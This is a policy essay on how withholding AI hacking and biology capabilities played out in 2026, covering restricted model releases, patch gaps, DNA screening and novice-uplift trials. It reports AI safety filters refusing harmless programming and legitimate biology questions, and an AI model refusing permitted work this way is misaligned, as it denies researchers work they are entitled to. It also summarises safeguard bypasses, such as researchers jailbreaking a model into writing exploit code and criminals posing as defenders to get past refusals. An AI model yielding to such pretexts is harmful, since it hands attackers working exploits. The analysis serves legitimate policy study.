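A few months' delay helps more against hacking than against faked nudes, because a company can repair flawed software before anyone attacks it, while nobody can alter a photograph to prevent its misuse with an image model. This advantage depends on people using the time to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, the US government, Zhipu and Moonshot each held back some AI hacking ability for two weeks to several months, with very different results.

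### April: a head start for about fifty organisations

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public to give its partners time to make repairs and itself time to work on safeguards. The partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. One early discovery was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many products use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

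The best evidence of what the head start achieved comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security bug fixes in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at roughly 420, so April's figure was about 14 times the earlier monthly average. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and about a third of another 111, which together make up nearly three-quarters of April's total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, which means that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

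Some of the rise would have happened anyway. Mozilla had already built a system in which AI models write and run tests to check whether suspected bugs are real. Its fixes had risen from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March, with help from public models and a batch of reports from Anthropic. More than 100 people then contributed code to the April effort. An organisation without such a system, or without the staff, would have got much less out of the same model.

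Not every fix prevented an attack. Firefox has several layers of protection, so a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, and Mozilla doesn't generally check whether an attacker could use a bug in practice. Its logs also contain many attempts by the models at a kind of attack that an earlier design change had already blocked. That change had removed the whole class of attacks without anyone having to find the individual bugs.

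On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now slower than finding them. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had been given or promised them.

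Anthropic also predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many developers. But attackers need only one downloadable model, so a hospital that had planned on having six months to prepare would have been late.

### June: an export order and a new open-weight model

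On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier the company had written that it had not developed safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. It had had two months since April to work on them, and it doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before launch.

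Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic had a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban covered the company's foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

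The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the bypass added almost no risk, because people could already download a model that did the same.

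The order also prevented little in the case of Mythos 5, but for a different reason. Anthropic had given the model only to vetted defenders, so only they lost access. They could fall back on Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

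The order can be defended as a precaution. A developer can switch a closed model back on, so acting on a false alarm takes the model offline for a few weeks, while ignoring a real alarm could do much more harm. But the officials had no published standard for telling a real alarm from a false one. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A method that yields only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion.

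Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, though sources differ on the date. CAISI says the weights were published on 16 June. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) dates the release to 13 June and calls it a response to the order. Zhipu can't have trained the model in those few days, so the order influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos at hacking, so it would not have qualified as a substitute for Mythos 5 under export law, which requires comparable quality.

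Graylin and Rosenwasser are more persuasive about trust. Companies abroad had just seen an American model become unavailable in an evening, and they could run GLM-5.2 on their own machines without the US government's permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That share was under 2% in late 2024. Most of the growth must have come before June, so the order can't explain it.

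Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 too. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could get round the model's refusals. Some told it they wanted to protect their own company. Baker adds that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had seen in real use was not very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

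### August to November: two Chinese developers hold something back

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them.

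| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Exploiting them | 54.4% | 78.0% |

A defender can start repairing a program with only the first ability, but an attacker needs both. Outside testing also found the model strong but behind the leading models. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

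Zhipu used the two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards while selected security partners worked with the model. The safeguards included a screen for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Little of this protection seems to have lasted after publication, since Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed the published model's safeguards. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

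The partners' repairs were a more lasting gain. Zhipu claimed, according to Axios, that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. That total covers several models, so it is unclear how many of the flaws were found in the two weeks. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers needed such tools as much as a few selected companies did.

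*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. A two-week pause gives a company with fast automatic updates time to fix the vulnerabilities the partners find, but it is far too short for a hospital that has to schedule downtime.

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That drop erased about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%, but it looks larger as a doubling of the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

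Removing training material has one advantage over refusals and screens, because a user can't switch it off. Someone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model, which takes data, chips and expertise. But GLM-5.3 had shown that one organisation could do this and publish the retrained model. Even with the material removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

### The patch gap

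The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. During this gap the fix helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

Comparing the two versions used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. Organisations built their update schedules around delays of that length. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast system for managing office computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of its machines and forces a restart on day 11.

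Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recent fixes for the core of Windows. The model built eight complete attacks, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, all before an organisation on that schedule would have received the update. Mythos Preview was still restricted when they published this in June, so the result was a warning about what others would soon be able to do.

By October a downloadable model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3 and the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model built a working attack on every version, using fixes that Mozilla had published but that hadn't yet reached users. If a user merely visited a web page, an attacker could have read files on that user's computer. Each attack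 cost roughly $1,000 in computing and took no more than two days.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all their Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. A criminal group would face some similar costs once and could then repeat the attack cheaply. Ament and colleagues spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, though they warn that a better open-weight model might succeed. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on, so the result should be harder to repeat.

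Each of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April removed a flaw for people who updated promptly, but also revealed it to attackers, who could exploit it during the patch gap against people who hadn't updated. Releasing more fixes without faster installation can therefore leave the slowest users worse off. Owners of industrial controls, medical devices and cheap internet-connected gadgets are the most likely to be harmed, because they often can't install fixes quickly or at all.

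Suppose an attacker needs two days to build an attack from a published fix. If users receive the fix after 19 days, the median wait for release among the Firefox fixes Xiao and colleagues studied, they are exposed for 17 days. A seven-day wait would reduce that to five. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can send them to users. Publishing the finished update would still reveal the change, but users could install it the same day.

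### Flaws found, attacks made, damage done

By mid-November, security databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic reported the figure in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, citing the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders have to know about a flaw to fix it, so a rise in recorded flaws is not in itself bad news.

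VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws had more than doubled, the number exploited had too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If AI had mainly been finding obscure flaws that no attacker would ever have used, the share should have fallen.

The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of attacks, because criminals may use one flaw against a single company or a million, and investigators often learn of an attack months later. More people were also looking for flaws and attacks in 2026, which would raise the counts of both. Exploitation has probably grown, but the data can't show by how much or what share of the growth came from open-weight models.

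Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The ledger can't cover everything the programme achieved, because Mythos Preview found 271 flaws for Firefox 150 alone, more than the total marked as fixed. Mozilla had more than 100 people working on its repairs, but many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers, and each report from Anthropic adds to their work.

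*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in October, which people began to call "Black October". They included flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The specialists whom companies call after a break-in were overstretched. Lambert read this as the system working, with more people and money going into repairs. It could equally mean that the system had no spare capacity for a worse month.

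There is much less evidence about attacks. In August researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have used an open-weight model. The man in Addis Ababa used only closed models.

Most of the attention to damage has gone to a few large incidents whose causes are uncertain. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert notes that the crypto industry was losing enormous sums to hackers long before these models existed, which makes it a bad place to look for a new effect. In November, a Fortune headline carried a cybersecurity expert's warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major US systems broke in six days. These incidents don't amount to a measured increase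 in harm from AI, but it would be rash to call the damage small.

A substantial increase in damage from cybercrime could also go unnoticed. In April, Anthropic guessed that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI added 5%, the extra damage would be $25 billion a year, but nobody measures cybercrime accurately enough to detect a 5% change.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

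Early in October, before most of the disclosures, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that security incidents would have increased, but because existing trends sped up rather than because risk suddenly jumped. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level of ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

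Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert quotes a stronger warning from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic's warning is hard to refute because it gives no probability or date. Lambert is right to ask people to treat such warnings as predictions that events can test.

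GLM-5.3 is not a clean test, however, because its weights came out after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If little happened in September, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or the repairs may have worked. An open release in April would have reached attackers before those flaws were fixed. Lambert's argument would be much stronger if defenders had not had a head start on the first downloadable model of this kind.

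A month is also a short time for criminals to change how they work, and Baker's remarks suggest that many lacked the skill. GLM-5.3 may also not be equivalent to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that comparable models "have now arrived", but Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Counted back from August, that lag would make it comparable to closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, the first downloadable equivalent may have been Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Anthropic's restriction would have held for about seven months instead of five.

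On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it works with software. He thought this was fine by the standards of someone already expecting trouble from AI, but that the word understated the turbulence for everyone else. He also gave more credit to people who had spoken of a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

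So the two sides are closer than they sound. Both expected more attacks and a lot of repair work. They disagree about whether the worst cases, such as a long failure of public infrastructure, were ever likely. No one has yet traced such a failure to these models.

Researchers could match products whose makers had Mythos Preview from April with similar products whose makers did not, and compare how often attackers exploited each group after August. A large difference would suggest that the head start mattered, although the partners' products might have done better anyway because Anthropic chose partners with large and often well-staffed security teams.

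### The case for wide access, and an objection

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, thinks restriction was the wrong policy from the start. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do, because they far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the software, so they can test it before release. A skilled team of attackers could already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI has less to add. Attackers also have little reason to rely on closed models, where their activity is monitored. Saxe would therefore make the best hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

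Mozilla's experience supports the claim that defenders can gain a lot. The Addis Ababa case counts against the claim about monitoring, since the man relied on closed models and their safeguards barely slowed him down. Saxe is probably right that a careful criminal would avoid a monitored service, but careless criminals evidently use them, and they may outnumber the careful ones.

Saxe also wants American laboratories to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he worries more about Chinese models running commands on servers throughout the democracies. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he warns that a model at GLM-5.2's level, running privately and unmonitored, could let criminals supervise teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in. The two positions are compatible only if depending on Chinese models is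 more dangerous than helping those attackers, and he doesn't estimate either danger.

The research nonprofit SaferAI opposes publishing such models at all. It tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that companies "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

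Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replies that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions. This is true of a browser that updates itself, since Mozilla can protect 200 million users with one release, but much less true of a hospital full of old equipment, where a technician must visit each machine. Having many defenders, which Saxe relies on, doesn't help the hospital either, because an attacker needs only one victim that is slow to patch.

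Saxe and Papadatos disagree less about closed models than they appear to. Papadatos objects to publishing weights, and Saxe's best argument is for monitored access. Wide monitored access would have reached the small teams and volunteer maintainers whom Glasswing left out, and the developer could still have cut off anyone it caught misusing the model. Anthropic's October access tiers are a step toward such access.

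### Which attackers the restrictions still stop

By December 2026 the prevention window had closed for some hacking tasks and some attackers, and remained partly open for others.

| Task | What downloadable models have done | State of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Routine break-ins | By June, probably enough to repeat the Addis Ababa attacks | Closed, even for people of modest skill |
| Finding flaws in software | GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 on Zhipu's figures | Closed for anyone who can rent the chips |
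| Attacking users who haven't yet received a fix | Six Firefox releases, but not Chrome | Closed for organised groups against some software |
| Taking over well-defended networks unaided | GLM-5.3 finished 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks; Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's networks but failed the hardest | Partly open |

Restrictions still do little to stop states. They mostly stop casual users who wouldn't bother to download a large model, criminals who can't set up and pay for one, and criminals who want to attack hardened targets but can't build the attack themselves.

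If a closed model is better at exploiting flaws than any downloadable one, restricting that skill still keeps some capability out of reach. On the August figures, Mythos 5 had such a lead over Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and the restriction had relatively small downsides as long as verified defenders could get access. The case was much weaker for filters that stopped ordinary users from finding flaws in their own code, since anyone could use GLM-5.3 for that.

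## Biological weapons: when information spreads but other barriers remain

A downloaded AI model can sometimes carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, because the target is software. A biological attack also requires laboratory work, usually with materials from a supplier and equipment that belongs to an institution. Prevention may therefore still be worthwhile after AI advice on biology has become freely available, because suppliers and institutions can still obstruct an attacker.

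*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) concludes that models run on a user's own hardware have ended both the detection of misuse and the enforcement of guardrails. This is largely true of detection by the model's developer, but a company that sells synthetic DNA can still see what a customer orders, whichever model the customer used.

### What an attacker needs besides information

| Need | What an AI model changes | Who can still obstruct the attacker after open release |
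|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A great deal: it explains, plans and finds sources | Almost nobody, once the model runs on a private machine |
| Practical skill | Something: it helps to diagnose mistakes, but a person must do the work | Teachers and colleagues, if the attacker needs training |
| Materials | Little: it can suggest what to buy but can't supply it | Companies that sell synthetic DNA and other supplies |
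| Equipment | Little so far | Laboratories, and firms that run experiments for customers |

The last row may change. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's newest model can do alone in a simulation with harmless organisms. If models could direct real laboratory robots, an attacker would need less practical skill, and the firms that own the robots would become a more important chokepoint.

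An attacker must get past every barrier, so the barriers' effects multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt an attack and face three barriers, knowledge, skill and materials. If a tenth of those who reach each barrier get past it, one person succeeds. If AI gave all 1,000 the knowledge, ten would succeed. A check on suppliers that stopped half of the remaining attackers would prevent an average of 0.5 successful attacks in the first case and five in the second. The spread of information therefore makes the supplier check ten times as valuable and a restriction on the AI model less valuable.

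The numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent. A trained biologist has the skill and probably also an account with a supplier.

### Written tests and laboratory work

AI models had overtaken most specialists on written questions by early 2025. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But an attacker has to be able to use that ability, so the more useful trials compare people with AI to people with only the internet.

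In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written and computing problems to 57 people with little biology experience. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

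The novices still got more than 80% of answers wrong, and the models usually did better alone than with a novice in charge. Only ten people took the written tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate their ability.

AISI's trials tested a task closer to laboratory work, which was writing a plan for one advanced virology procedure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those using only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory tests have since shown that such AI-written plans can work. However, a person who can write a workable plan may not be able to carry it out.

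The strongest public evidence on physical work comes from the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The novices worked in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques. Their tasks used a harmless virus and stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

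| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Learned to keep cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but it probably didn't make success five times as likely.

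Nine completions are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial was also easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

### Why the novices failed

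One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. An AI model that only describes a technique can't pass much of this on. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another cause. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them, a choice that a computer can make without any lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12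 of those succeeded.

So the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

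*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity planners rely too much on inexperience as a barrier to misuse. It says that novices can learn manual techniques in weeks and that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, although diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells growing, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the whole sequence in eight weeks, so people who learn individual techniques quickly may still fail to finish a project.

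People can now download more capable models than those used in the trial. CAISI judged one of them, GLM-5.2, to be similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which came out about four months after the trial ended. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would provide the most useful new evidence on this question, but it would need many more participants or easier tasks to give a clear answer.

### Why an answer may not help

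Open-weight models are more willing than American closed ones to discuss sensitive biology. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered such questions much more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. SaferAI later found that the model refused nothing, which is further evidence that it is willing to answer.

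Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a safety test measured and what claims that supports. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. This supports the claim that GLM-5.2's refusals are a weak barrier, but doesn't show that the answers would help an attacker, who needs them to be correct, usable and better than a web search. Participants in Active Site's trial sent an average of 23 requests a day and received plenty of answers, some of which caused them to fail the task. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more informative because it scored accuracy and compared the model with those already available.

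Closed models were not much of a barrier in 2025 either. In the written trial, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. This suggests that refusals rarely stopped a persistent novice, although the figure counts an absence of complaints and many of the questions would have looked innocent.

Developers have since tightened their filters, which also hinders some honest researchers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a question about a diagnostic laboratory method to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The expert who wrote the question scored the best answers from two open-weight models at 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models, but the filter blocked useful work for this researcher while a complete answer was available elsewhere for five cents.

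Monitoring can catch people whom refusals don't stop. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which the company blocked scientists who had used Claude for worrying biological research. The public trials mostly study novices, but a trained person needs less help and can recognise a wrong answer, so their results may understate what AI adds for the people best placed to misuse it.

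### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and developers can do the same with dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data and left one model's data unfiltered.

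The filter worked in two stages. A keyword list flagged documents, and a small AI classifier then selected which of those to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about threat-related biology when they couldn't compare a set of possible answers. Their abilities in unrelated subjects didn't suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtering still withstood this training, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

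That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a state or well-funded group could afford far more computing power. The questions also covered public science as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were much weaker than those people download today. Nobody can infer from these results how a filtered model the size of Kimi K3 would behave.

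A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. They point out that somebody who can find the right passage could simply read it. This is only partly reassuring, since a novice may need the model to explain it.

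Some specialised biology models, which work with genetic sequences rather than ordinary text, have the same problem. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving sensitive data out of such models slows or deters attackers but does not block them, because others can add data to an open model. AI coding assistants have reduced the computational skill this takes. Withholding a tool altogether may not work for long either. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, this would undermine controls on who may use the originals.

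Filtering also gives little protection unless every developer near the frontier does it, since an attacker can choose any of their models. Still, it requires so few resources that it is worth using in new models. It may have a further advantage for closed models, because the developer can keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted researchers.

### Screening orders for DNA

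Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Companies that screen these orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

The main weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. Members of the industry's largest screening consortium have long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world market. But market share reflects where ordinary customers buy, and an attacker who knows which companies don't screen will go to one of those. If that company delivers, the other companies' screening doesn't prevent the purchase. A more useful measure is the difficulty of finding a seller that doesn't screen.

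Screening can also fail where it exists. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's genetic code from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the order. The checks were poor at the time, but a company can improve its screening for all future customers at once. The developer of a published AI model can't do the same for its safeguards.

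American law leaves much of DNA screening to the companies that sell DNA. Federal rules from 2024 required scientists with government grants to buy from suppliers that screen. Terrorists, the buyers who matter most, are unlikely to have such grants, so the rules probably wouldn't cover them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. In September 2026, Gounder was still describing gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research.

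Responding to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon considers biology harder to police than nuclear technology because laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors can look for. But he calls screening people who want to use advanced DNA-making tools promising. Such screening would matter more as laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA, because an attacker with such a machine wouldn't need to order it.

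### Very large harms and very weak estimates

A measure that stops few attackers can be worthwhile if an attack would do enough damage. If a biological attack that would cause $1 trillion in damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, screening that prevents one in twenty such attacks is worth $500 million a year. Screening that prevents the same share of a crime that costs $1 billion a year is worth only $50 million. A restriction that isn't worth its cost against ordinary hacking may therefore be worth it against biological weapons.

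But nobody knows the probability, and at 0.01% the same screening would be worth only $5 million a year. No attack of this kind has happened with AI help, so we can't calculate a rate from past cases, and forecasts can't easily replace that evidence. Before the results of Active Site's trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. They overestimated both groups, and the benefit of AI most of all, even though a controlled experiment with a known design is much easier to forecast than a real attack.

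If a large enough catastrophe outweighed every drawback of prevention, a government could also justify almost any restriction, including a ban on most biology teaching. But prevention can itself lead to large losses, since a filter that delays work on a vaccine could result in many deaths in a natural epidemic.

A better response to the weak estimates is to prefer measures whose value doesn't depend on them. Checking DNA orders burdens few honest customers, so it could be worthwhile even if the estimated danger is low. Blocking all detailed biology questions burdens many researchers, so it needs a high estimate to justify it, especially if an open-weight model will answer the same questions. Filters that stop only the most dangerous requests and exempt verified researchers fall somewhere between. They remain worth having on closed models as long as those models give better advice than downloadable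 ones.

### Predictions about a first attack

The view that AI advice is removing the last serious barrier for novices remains hard to reconcile with the view that materials and practical skill will keep stopping nearly all of them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper of the *Deep Ignorance* team and others published in October 2026, offers a way to make such disagreements testable. It contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help may occur, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute.

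For biology, the details of an attack or a failed plot would bear on the choice between restricting models and guarding other chokepoints.

| What investigators might find | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A novice succeeded with a downloaded model's advice and an unchecked order | Screening suppliers, and filtering the data of future open models |
| A closed model helped after the attacker got past its filters | Stronger filters and monitoring on closed models |
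| A trained scientist succeeded and used AI very little | Checks on laboratories and staff |
| A novice had good AI advice but a supplier refused the order | Continued prevention after open release |

Both sides should say in advance which of these they expect, because people can interpret almost any attack as confirming what they already believed. Predictions about how an attack would happen also can't establish how likely one is.

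Failed plots are likely to be more common than successful ones, and they show where the attackers got stuck. Governments could learn a lot by recording, for each plot they uncover, which AI model the plotters used, whether its advice was correct and what stopped them. They could publish the totals without the technical details.

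## Adaptation: what it requires, how long it takes and where it fails

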